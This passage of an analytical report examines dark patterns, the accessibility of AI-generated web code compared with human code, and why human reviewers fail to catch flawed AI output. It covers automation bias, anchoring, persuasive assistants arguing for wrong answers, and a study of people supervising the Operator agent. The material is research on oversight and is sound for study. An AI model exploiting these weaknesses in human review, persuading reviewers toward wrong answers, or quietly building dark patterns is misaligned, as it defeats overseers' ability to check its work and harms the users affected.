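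Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, according to B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case over Prime enrollment*. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Settles FTC Suit Alleging Prime Membership Trickery for $2.5 Billion* includes a statement from Amazon spokesperson Mark Blafkin, who said that the company and its executives "have always followed the law" and that it works hard to make joining and cancelling clear and simple. California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims* reports that Amazon also said the settlement's requirements largely match the process it had already used for several years.

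The $2.5 billion settlement does not establish whether Amazon's designers noticed a problem, whether any of them objected, or whether managers overruled them. Answering those questions would require internal documents and testimony. If the FTC's allegation is correct, teaching Amazon's staff to recognise dark patterns would not have solved the problem, because the people in charge already knew about them.

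The order requires Amazon to disclose the terms of Prime clearly and obtain customers' express, informed consent. Amazon must also let them cancel easily by the same method they used to sign up, and an independent monitor will check that it does. The two executives pay nothing, but they must comply with the order for three years. In effect, the order gives easy cancellation legal backing that a designer's objection lacks.

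The money involved could also make such an objection hard to win. California Insider puts Amazon's subscription revenue for the second quarter of 2025 at more than $12 billion. At that rate, the settlement equals about 19 days of subscription revenue. Most of that revenue presumably came from people who wanted their subscriptions, so the comparison doesn't show that the alleged practices were profitable. But with this much revenue, even a small rise in cancellations could cost Amazon far more than a designer's salary.

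### Training, incentives and authority

Oversight removes a dark pattern only if someone recognises it, objects to it and wins the argument. Suppose that a reviewer recognises half of the dark patterns in a product, objects to half of those and wins half of the arguments. The team would then remove one in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Training the reviewer to recognise every dark pattern would raise that only to one in four, so a course on dark patterns may have disappointing results. The recognition figure is close to the detection rate for ordinary users, but the other two are invented.

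Training would still be worthwhile for the patterns people miss most, such as hidden options and bundled consent. Some evidence suggests that pointing people to suspicious elements helps. *Deceptive patterns*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that mobile users found around 165 deceptive patterns in a sample unaided and 453 with a tool called UIGuard. However, the tool helped users during the task, and the improvement may not last without it. None of the studies above tested the same designers before and after training.

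Incentives affect whether a reviewer objects to a problem, and probably also whether they notice it. A designer whose bonus depends on newsletter sign-ups has a reason to see a pre-ticked box as a convenience. The coffee company could make the effect on members visible by reporting how many started to cancel but gave up, next to the number who stayed.

Even if the coffee company's designer recognised every trick on the cancellation page and objected to each one, the product manager could still keep them all. To give the designer real authority, the company would have to let her block the release, or send the dispute to someone whose own target isn't low churn. It should also record her objections and who made the decision. If the page later harms customers, that record would help show whether she missed the problem or was overruled.

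## Is AI-generated code less accessible than human code, and what can only people find?

AI-generated code is probably no less accessible than human code, at least in the faults that software can detect. In the most direct comparison so far, two AI models rebuilt parts of ten websites with slightly fewer detectable accessibility failures than the human originals had. But automated checkers can't detect whether a label makes sense, and they often miss places where a keyboard user gets lost. People can find these faults, though even trained experts often disagree about what counts as one.

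### Rebuilding ten websites

In *Human or LLM?*, Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder rewrite the code that draws the pages of ten open-source projects' public websites, including those of Django, Flutter and PostgreSQL. There were no written specifications to give the models, so one copy of each model first summarised the original code block by block. A second copy, which never saw the original, wrote new code from the summaries. Its instructions didn't mention accessibility.

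The researchers confirmed that the rebuilt pages kept the content and layout of the originals, then ran two automated checkers, AChecker and QualWeb, on both versions. Their measure is the inaccessibility rate:

inaccessibility rate = elements with a violation ÷ elements that could have one

If the rules apply to 40 links, images and form fields on a page and 10 of them break a rule, the violation rate is 0.25. On AChecker, the average rate was 0.425 for the human code, 0.347 for GPT-4o's and 0.348 for Qwen's. On QualWeb, which applies different rules, it was 0.125 for the human code, 0.105 for GPT-4o's and 0.113 for Qwen's.

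The models did best on basic requirements. On AChecker, GPT-4o's code had nearly 49% fewer contrast failures than the human code and over 70% fewer problems with alternative text, the description that a screen reader speaks in place of an image. Contrast failures made up 80% of violations, so the overall rate mainly measures colour choices. The rate also gives every violation the same weight, so a pale caption counts as much as an unlabelled payment button.

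Both models struggled with ARIA attributes, and Suh and colleagues conclude that they did worse than human developers on it. Part of this may come from the test itself. Many ARIA rules concern the relation between two parts of a page, as in this example:

```html
<h2 id="cancel-title">Cancel your membership</h2>

<section aria-labelledby="cancel-heading"> ... </section>
```

The section should take its name from the heading, but it refers to "cancel-heading" and the heading's ID is "cancel-title", so the section has no name. A model that writes one block at a time can easily make this mistake because the other block isn't in its input. The researchers worked in blocks because 93% of files displayed properly that way, compared with only 15% when a model rewrote them whole. A coding agent that can open every file in a project might do better.

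The models' average advantage also depends heavily on one or two projects. GPT-4o beat the human code on six of the ten projects, and two of those, Foundation and Flutter, account for over 80% of its lead on AChecker. Without them, the average is 0.380 for the human code and 0.363 for GPT-4o. Qwen did worse than the human code on six projects under QualWeb, and leads on average only because of Flutter. Overall, the models seem to have been about as good as the people.

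The models also had an advantage because people had already decided what each page should contain and how to arrange it. Someone who types "build me a checkout" gives a model far less guidance. However, the human code came from established projects with 28 to 1,392 contributors, and any review it received still left violations on more than four in ten of the elements AChecker tested.

### Asking for accessible code

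Suh and colleagues then tested three ways of asking the models for accessible code. The first added an instruction to follow WCAG and avoid violations. The second also gave a correct and an incorrect example for each type of violation found in the first test. The third gave the WCAG instruction, then had the model review its own code and fix any problems it found.

They also built a system called FeedA11y, which works in a loop:

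1. A model writes the code without any accessibility instructions.
2. A second model writes a report on the violations, using one checker's rules, tests based on WCAG, and the colours and other styles that apply to each element.
3. A model reasons about each reported violation, changes only the affected code and assesses whether the fix worked.
4. The loop repeats until nothing changes, or for at most three rounds.

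To keep the test fair, the researchers scored the result with whichever checker had not supplied the rules. The table shows the average inaccessibility rates.

| | AChecker, GPT-4o | AChecker, Qwen | QualWeb, GPT-4o | QualWeb, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| No mention of accessibility | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| Instruction to follow WCAG | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.112 | 0.121 |
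| Instruction with examples | 0.449 | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.111 |
| Self-review | 0.381 | 0.423 | 0.112 | 0.122 |
| FeedA11y | 0.292 | 0.300 | 0.112 | 0.107 |

Asking the models for accessible code made the average result worse in 11 of 12 cases. Suh and colleagues explain that the models added accessibility attributes too freely, including where they conflicted with the rest of the code.

That may be right, but a single project can change the ranking. On PostgreSQL's site, self-review raised GPT-4o's AChecker rate from 0.069 to 0.749, while on Node.js's site it lowered the rate from 0.574 to 0.169. Without PostgreSQL, self-review would have a better (lower) rate than the plain prompt, 0.340 compared with 0.377. These results don't justify dropping accessibility instructions, but they are a reason for a team to check how such an instruction affects its own pages.

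FeedA11y had the lowest rate in three of the four columns. With GPT-4o and QualWeb it did slightly worse than the plain prompt, so the researchers' claim that it consistently beats the other methods is too strong. It also did better than the human code on two projects too new to have been in the models' training data, with rates of 0.147 and 0.155 against 0.225.

The information about styles helped most. Removing it raised the rate by 15%, which makes sense because judging contrast requires knowing both colours. Even in FeedA11y's best AChecker result, 29% of the elements broke a rule.

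### Sites built from a prompt

An older study is closer to how people use these tools. In *Does ChatGPT Generate Accessible Code?* (2024), Aljedaani and colleagues had 88 web developers create websites with ChatGPT. Suh and colleagues report that 84% of the sites had accessibility issues, and that ChatGPT could fix about 70% of the violations in its own code and in other people's. In the same year, software detected failures on 95.9% of popular home pages. Those pages differ too much from the ChatGPT sites to show that ChatGPT did better, but the 84% isn't evidence that it did worse.

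A more recent test by AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility services, has the same problem. KESQ's *Study* (2026) reports that AudioEye asked five tools, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Lovable, to build a news site, an online shop and a financial services site that met WCAG. The tools did not meet basic accessibility standards, which suggests that mentioning WCAG in the prompt isn't enough. But since nearly all popular home pages fail too, the test doesn't show whether AI tools do worse than human developers.

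A test of coding agents also has to separate the effect of the agent from the effect of the model inside it. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) pairs each of three agents with each of four models, and covers 90 generated sites and 22 combinations of agent, model and reasoning effort. It repeats some runs because the same prompt can produce a different site each time.

### Did AI make the web less accessible in 2026?

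Every February WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, runs its checker, WAVE, on the home pages of the top million websites. The 2026 results were worse than those of 2025, and several writers blame AI. McSaveney (2026), in *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build*, links the decline to faster site building. Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, argues that a model trained on an inaccessible web will reproduce its accessibility problems.

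WebAIM (2026) reports that the average number of detected errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) reports that the share of home pages with at least one detected WCAG failure rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The change looks less dramatic in the longer series, which also draws on WebAIM (2023), WebAIM (2024) and WebAIM (2025).

| Year | Pages with detected failures | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 100 elements |
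|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 | 955 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 96.3% | 50.0 | 1,050 | 4.8 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 | 4.1 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 3.9 |

Both 2026 figures are close to those of 2024, so the reversal wiped out one year of progress. Gullo writes that it wiped out six, but the share of failing pages was higher in 2019, at 97.8%.

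Ott suggests that a statistician would probably call the change in that share normal variation. Random sampling can't explain it, because with a million pages, sampling would move the figure by only about 0.02 percentage points, and it moved by 1.1. But changes to the list of sites or the checker could also affect the figure. In 2024, errors per page rose by 13.6%, more than in 2026, and WebAIM said that a new list of sites and more comprehensive tests in WAVE might explain some of that year's changes.

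Pages also got bigger. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* gives the 2026 average as 1,437 elements and calls this a 22.5% increase in one year. The increase from WebAIM's own 2025 figure is about 14%, and 22.5% is the increase since 2024. If errors had grown in proportion to page size since 2025, there would have been 58 per page in 2026, slightly more than WebAIM found. WebAIM warns against relying on errors per element, since a developer can lower that rate by adding empty containers. Still, page size alone could account for the rise in errors.

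AI may still be making pages less accessible, because it may be one reason they are growing. In Suh's test, GPT-4o's code had an 18% lower rate of violations than the human code, but a page with about 22% more elements would have just as many violations. A tool that makes code easier to produce could therefore increase the number of violations on the average page, even while lowering the rate per element.

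The scan can't settle the matter because it doesn't record who or what wrote each page. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), which analyses a separate, larger web crawl, notes that there is no reliable way yet to tell whether AI helped create a site.

The timing also makes AI a doubtful main cause. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) dates the scan to February 2026. Coding agents' share of GitHub's pull requests more than doubled after the scan, between March and September 2026, so the 2027 scan should be a better test of AI's effect.

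### What a checker cannot judge

Checkers are dependable when a rule comes down to arithmetic or to whether something exists. WCAG defines contrast, for example, as

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the brightness of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 to 1. White has a brightness of 1 and a common mid-grey about 0.32, so grey text on white has a ratio of 1.05 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.8. That is well short of the required 4.5, and no one needs to look at the page to find out.

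Many other requirements depend on what a page means or how it behaves. HTTP Archive cites a comparison from GOV.UK, the British government's website, in which every popular checker found less than half of the accessibility errors. Such percentages depend on whether one counts individual faults or kinds of fault. Suppose a page has 30 pieces of pale text and one pop-up that keyboard users can't leave. A checker that finds all the pale text but not the pop-up has found 97% of the faults and half of the kinds of fault, but it has missed the only fault that makes the page unusable.

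Three invented examples from the coffee company's website show what gets through. The first is a picture of a small bag of decaf:

```html
<img src="bag-04.jpg" alt="Dark roast coffee, 1 kg bag">
```

The image has alternative text, so it passes. But the text is wrong, and a blind customer who relies on it may order the wrong coffee. Only a person or tool that compares the image with the text can notice the error.

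In the second example, a button opens a confirmation box:

```html
<button onclick="document.getElementById('box').hidden = false">
  Cancel membership
</button>

<!-- 60 other links and buttons -->

<div id="box" role="dialog" aria-label="Confirm cancellation" hidden>
  <button>Yes, cancel</button>
</div>
```

The confirmation box appears in the middle of the screen, but it comes last in the code and nothing moves the keyboard focus to it. A mouse user can click "Yes, cancel" at once. A keyboard user has to press Tab through 60 other links and buttons first, and a screen reader user may not find out that the box has opened. A checker that scans the page before anyone has clicked will find that the button and the box are both labelled. HTTP Archive says automated tools are limited in checking focus order and recommends testing it manually. A tester can find this fault in a minute by trying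 to cancel with only the keyboard.

The third example has labels, but they are useless:

```html
<p>Stay with us and keep your price.</p>
<button>Continue</button>
<p>End your membership today.</p>
<button>Continue</button>
```

If two buttons on a page are both labelled "Continue", sighted users can tell them apart by the sentences above them. Screen reader users often jump from button to button, so they would hear "Continue" twice without those sentences. If the company benefits from the confusion, the design is also a dark pattern.

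### Faults of meaning in AI-made pages

Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026), in *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, call faults like the useless labels "semantic" because the required code is present but contains no useful information for the user. They had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o generate 300 pages, then used the same three models to judge the pages for six kinds of semantic fault. Vague button labels such as "Submit" and links such as "Read more" each accounted for about a quarter of the faults they found, and poor alternative text for a fifth.

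The total number of faults is uncertain because Calò and colleagues report 541, or nearly two per page, but the counts for each kind of fault in their chart add up to 1,086. The study also had no human-made pages for comparison, and people make the same mistakes. In 2025, WebAIM found links such as "click here" on 13.7% of popular home pages, and 13.4% of the alternative texts were questionable or repetitive.

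Automated checks can catch some of these faults. WebAIM's figures count the alternative text "image" as questionable, although Calò and colleagues write that it passes every automated check. A list of suspicious words is enough to catch it. Faults are harder to catch when the words look sensible but don't fit the page.

To measure how well the judges worked, the researchers made 721 copies of the pages, each with one planted fault. Gemini found 91.7% of the faults, Claude 83.7% and GPT 79.9%. On average, the judges found 95% of the bad alternative texts but only 68% of the headings that didn't match the text below them, and GPT found only about half of those headings. Gemini's results varied most when it judged the same page several times, so a team using it would benefit from running it more than once.

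These detection rates are far higher than the 47% that ordinary users achieved with dark patterns, but the planted faults were fairly crude. For alternative text, Calò and colleagues give the example of the word "image". The judges also received only each page's code, so they couldn't compare a description with its picture and would have no reason to question the label on the decaf. A model that can see images might catch that mistake, but this study didn't test that.

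Judging pages this way is a typical use of language models in accessibility research. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review, found that most studies use the models for narrow tasks, such as writing alternative text or spotting violations, and few use them to maintain a product's accessibility over time.

### How well experts agree

Calò and colleagues also asked four experts to judge 324 elements, including links, images and buttons, from nine pages. All four were researchers with graduate-level training in web accessibility, and two had done accessibility audits. They received written definitions and practised on two pages first. Even so, their agreement was about 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

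A kappa of 0.24 is low. If two experts each marked 20 out of 100 elements as faulty, they would have about 8 in common at that kappa, compared with about 4 if they had chosen at random. Each would have marked about 12 that the other thought were fine.

The disagreements were mostly about borderline cases, such as whether "Submit" is clear enough on a page with a single form, or whether "company logo" is an adequate description. Either answer is defensible. "Submit" is vague on its own, but a person who has just filled in the only form on a page knows what it will do.

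The experts also agreed poorly with the researchers' record of planted faults, with an average kappa of 0.23, compared with 0.69 to 0.94 for the AI judges. This doesn't show that AI is better than experts at finding accessibility failures, because the planted faults followed set patterns that suit a model, and the experts may have given more weight to context. The figures are also rough, since they come from four people and nine pages. They still give some reason to doubt that a trained person will reliably catch what software misses. A company that relies on one specialist's opinion may get a different list of faults from another specialist.

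Companies could reduce this problem by having two specialists review the same page separately and then discuss their differences. Discussion helped Chen and colleagues' annotators, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't help here. This would at least double the cost of reviewing a page, so it makes most sense for pages that people can't avoid, such as sign-up, payment and cancellation.

### Testing with disabled users

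Neither a checker nor an expert can determine for certain whether a fault would stop a disabled person from using the page. Suh et al. and Calò et al. both acknowledge this and call for studies with disabled people. Someone who uses a screen reader every day might ignore a vague "Read more" link that follows a clear heading, but give up on a form that rejects an address without an explanation.

Users can also report problems that the guidelines leave out. HTTP Archive notes that not all accessibility issues have matching criteria in WCAG. For example, in a comment on WebAIM's article about the 2026 results, a reader who adapts computers for disabled people complains that accessibility audits ignore cookie banners. The banners vary in layout and wording from site to site, and each one is a barrier for someone who needs 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer to a button. The web can be exhausting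 for that person to use even if every banner passes a contrast check.

User testing also misses some problems. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* includes three blind testers alongside its automated process, which is better than relying on software alone. But blind testers can't report that text is too pale, and without sighted help they can't know that a plausible description belongs to a different picture, such as when decaf is described as dark roast. People who use a keyboard because of a tremor, or who find long sentences hard to follow, will run into other problems.

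It would make sense for the coffee company to run a checker first and fix what it finds, so that people don't spend time finding missing labels. The company could then ask a few people with different disabilities to join, change an order and cancel, and watch where they get stuck. The cancellation page deserves particular attention because a member who can't get through it keeps paying.

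## Why do people approve AI output that they should reject?

Checking AI output takes effort and often finds no errors, so people check less, and they seldom find out what they missed. Even careful, well-meaning people do this. It helps when reviewers get feedback on their mistakes and when they make up their minds before they see the AI's answer. A reviewer who opens a finished page and clicks "Approve" sees the AI's answer first and gets no feedback afterward.

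### Less checking when the system is usually right

Psychologists described this problem long before AI was used to build products. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on how people work with automated systems. They found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of the system, occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A tester who has to check AI output while closing ten other tickets works under the same conditions.

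Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that giving a reliable system less attention is reasonable at first. If nothing bad happens for a while, though, people may slip into what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Suppose 95 of every 100 AI-made pages are fine and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing all 100 takes about 33 hours and changes at most five decisions. Someone who approves every page unread saves those hours and is still right 95% of the time. The five bad pages may harm thousands of customers whom the reviewer never meets.

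The extra care people take after a visible failure can also wear off quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible error. They resolved the defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Eleven tasks is a very small sample, and the paper calls this evidence suggestive. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's outcome didn't correct that confidence.

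*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes what seems to be the same experiment, with 36 people overseeing a coding agent. It attributes the misses to people running routine tests instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. On the coffee company's cancellation page, a routine test would be checking that the page loads, while trying to cancel with only the keyboard could expose a particular fault.

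Approving is also easier than rejecting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In a product team, approval takes one click, while a rejection usually means writing an explanation and reviewing the page again.

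Feedback can make people less likely to accept wrong AI output. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants argued for the wrong answer every time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, these assistants persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they persuaded people 48% of the time, and an assistant that was always right persuaded them no more often (38%). Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

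These rates don't transfer to product review, because the questions were hard and the assistants had instructions to persuade. But reviewers of dark patterns may get misleading feedback, which is worse than none, because a design that successfully tricks users can look like an improvement in the weekly report.

### How often people give in to wrong advice

People deferred to AI much less in some experiments. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point and from the general public made an identification, saw advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. The West Point group switched to follow wrong advice at a rate of 9.0%, and the public group at 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to follow wrong advice.

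*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts moved their estimate to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. This corrected a mistake 29 times, but 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

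In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may be why the rates were so low. Both also counted only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. Automation bias also causes errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem that the system didn't flag (*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains the distinction). Approving a faulty page is usually an error of omission. The coding agent says the cancellation page is ready without mentioning the pale grey link, so nobody looks for it.

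### Anchoring on a finished draft

Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or proposal on later judgement. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend. The judge then more readily notices information that fits the prediction than information that doesn't.

A finished page could have a similar effect, although the example concerns a score rather than a design. Before the coffee company's page exists, a designer might ask what a member needs to cancel, and answer that a link and a confirmation are enough. Once the page is on the screen, the designer asks instead whether anything is wrong with it, and the list of lost benefits and the offer to pause look like normal parts of a cancellation page.

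Fluent language may add to the effect. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI system was substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, and that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which fluent AI help left people feeling strongly that they understood, though they learned the least. A developer who reads an agent's well-written summary of its changes could easily feel that he has reviewed the changes themselves.

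Making people decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, but it also makes them less willing to accept the system. This would take little effort at the coffee company. The designer could list the steps and options the page needs before anyone runs the prompt, then compare the result with her list. Asking the agent to explain its design is less dependable. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. "Cancelling takes two clicks" is a useful explanation because anyone can count the clicks.

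### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners and is hard to reduce. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* confirms the drop in accuracy and attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

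Asking approvers for a signature may not help much. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), people signed a pledge before searching for rare targets. The pledge reduced misses when the targets were letters, but not when they were cancers in mammograms. False feedback about missed cancers reduced misses in one experiment but increased false alarms. A sign-off resembles the pledge, so a company shouldn't assume that a named approver will notice more than an anonymous one.

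Rarity can't explain every failure to notice dark patterns, since over half of the components in Chen and colleagues' audit contained one. Rarity is a better explanation for missed dark patterns in search panels, where under 6% contained one, or for missed severe accessibility failures in otherwise sound pages. But common faults can also seem rare to a reviewer who doesn't notice them. If half of all pages contain a dark pattern and she notices it on one in nine of those pages, she will think about 6% of pages have a problem.

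As AI tools improve, reviewers may miss a larger share of the remaining faults, but users could still be better off. Suppose the number of faulty pages per hundred falls from 50 to 5, and the share of them that a reviewer catches falls from 50% to 30%. The reviewer would then let through 3.5 faulty pages per hundred instead of 25.

### Losing the skill to judge

A reviewer needs to know what a good page looks like, and people usually learn that by making pages. If AI makes most pages, practitioners may lose that knowledge or never gain it. There is less evidence for this than for lapses of attention.

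The closest experiment is in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified samples of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice whenever 60% of the cells were dark. People with the AI's help misclassified 32% to 35% of those samples, compared with 4% for people without it. A second phase tested whether people had adopted the AI's mistake. The error rate on such samples was 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning about its errors, 15% for those who had been warned, and 6% for those who had never had its help.

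This shows that people can pick up a system's errors within one session, but not that designers lose their judgement over years. Something similar could still happen with interfaces. Designers in Ye and colleagues' study already defended bright "Accept" buttons because they saw them everywhere, and AI tools that reproduce these buttons will make them look even more normal.

### Whether people and AI do better together

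Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of over 100 experimental studies, with 370 effect sizes. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Their measure was Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation

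On average, combinations of a person and an AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone (95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.39 below). If the better of the two scored 80 points alone, with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would score about 77.7. Combinations did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

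*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI. It covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). For example, a person who is right 80% of the time might reach 85% by working with an AI that would be right 90% of the time alone.

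The 2024 analysis also found that the type of task mattered. In the 2026 data, AI alone did much better than people alone on decision tasks, while the two did about equally well at creating things. Product review involves both, because the AI creates a page and a person then decides whether to approve it. People and AI working together also tended to do better when they handled different parts of the task. That would favour having software check contrast and asking people whether the labels make sense.

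Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average predicts how well a particular team will do. Only 171 of the newer effect sizes include a score for AI alone, and AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with small human audits. Most importantly for product review, a team can score well on average and still miss a rare, serious harm. The results do show that adding a person doesn't always improve a decision, and that it helps most when the person knows something the AI doesn't.

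### Green's argument against oversight rules

Many governments require a person to oversee the algorithms that their agencies use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy researcher Ben Green argues that such rules can make matters worse. The rules rely on people to correct an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility, but the vast majority of the research suggests that people can't do so reliably. Having an overseer still makes the algorithm seem safe to adopt. Vendors and policymakers then face less accountability for the harm it does, because someone else was supposed to prevent it.

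The argument applies easily to the coffee company. "A person reviews everything we ship" sounds reassuring, and if the cancellation page causes trouble, the company can point to the person who approved it.

Green's evidence concerns government and other decision systems. Unreliable review can still be useful. If a reviewer catches half of ten faulty pages, only five reach customers. But if having a reviewer makes managers feel safe enough to have AI build three times as many pages, 30 will be faulty and 15 will get through, more than the ten that would have reached customers without the reviewer or the extra pages. Review makes things worse when it replaces other safeguards or encourages more risk, and a company can avoid that by measuring what its reviewers catch before it relies on them.

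### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but argue that oversight can work if the person in charge meets four conditions. The cancellation page example shows how hard those conditions are to meet.

- *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. The colleague who reviews the pull request can refuse to approve it. If the product manager can simply ask another colleague, though, that refusal is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work. Customer support staff hear the complaints but can't change the page at all.

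- *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the risk and how to reduce it. A colleague who reads only the code may not realise how pale the cancel link looks. The accessibility specialist will find that the keyboard can't reach it, but she may not know that the brief said "Keep churn low", or that the next screen offers only a pause.

- *Self-control* is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. A tester at the end of a long afternoon of nearly identical pages may not manage that, however conscientious she is.

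- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. The product manager has a churn target, so every improvement to the page counts against her. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a recruiter who must both pick the best candidates and keep the selection fair.

No one at the coffee company clearly meets all four conditions. The product manager can block the page but has a conflicting target. The specialist has suitable intentions and some of the knowledge, but she cannot block the page. Even if she could, she would also need to see the brief and the whole cancellation process.

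Power may also affect how well people understand a situation. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. Motivation matters too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends making the overseer's role satisfying but concedes that design may not stop someone with conflicting interests.

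Sterz and colleagues note that making people justify their decisions may improve their attention, but that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a bad result stand. If the coffee company requires written reasons for rejections, it should require them for approvals too.

The conditions don't refute Green, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient" and don't measure how often real overseers have it. But a company can check the conditions before it claims that its products have human oversight. The first three are also Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility.

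### Supervising an agent that meets dark patterns

The most relevant experiment on supervision and dark patterns is in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). A GUI agent is an AI system that uses websites on a person's behalf by clicking and typing. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone, such as buying a product, and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. To supervise, they watched a recording of Operator at work, which they could pause, let run to show approval, or skip if they disagreed. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

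The table shows the share of people who avoided each of the eight dark patterns with the most informative results. It also shows what Operator did in an earlier test without supervision.

| Dark pattern | Person alone | Person supervising | Operator unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected option | 33% | 80% | Asked the user |
| Trick question | 45% | 82% | Asked the user |
| Forced disclosure of data | 25% | 50% | Asked the user |
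| Hidden information | 20% | 33% | Asked the user |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% | Asked the user |
| Extra item in the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Bait and switch | 70% | 92% | Avoided it |
| Misleading claims about other buyers | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |

On the other eight tasks, between 83% and 100% of people avoided the dark pattern when working alone, and everyone did when supervising. Averaged over all 16 tasks, avoidance rose from 72% to 85%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their figures show ten improvements, four ties at 100% and two declines. Each percentage for a single task comes from about 11 people, so one person can move it by nine points.

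It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from human oversight. Operator had avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself, so in those tasks a supervisor may only have had to let the recording play. In the five tasks where it had stopped to ask the user, supervisors avoided the dark pattern 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Some of that gain came from supervisors who, often without recognising the dark pattern, abandoned a task because the agent had done something unexpected.

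Supervising also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, often missing something as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

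This narrowing probably also happens in product review. A developer who follows a coding agent's progress, or reads its summary, sees what the agent chose to build and may not think about what it left out. On the cancellation page, he could check every element and still not notice that none of them cancels the membership.

The avoidance rates carry over much less well. Participants acted as customers and could skip a task without penalty, whereas a practitioner who stops a release delays colleagues and may have to defend the decision. Operator also encountered dark patterns that other people had built, and its rules made it stop before sensitive steps. Participants almost always looked closely when it asked them to confirm something. An AI model that builds a dark pattern itself may give no such signal. In Krauß and colleagues' 20 sessions, ChatGPT gave one mild caution.

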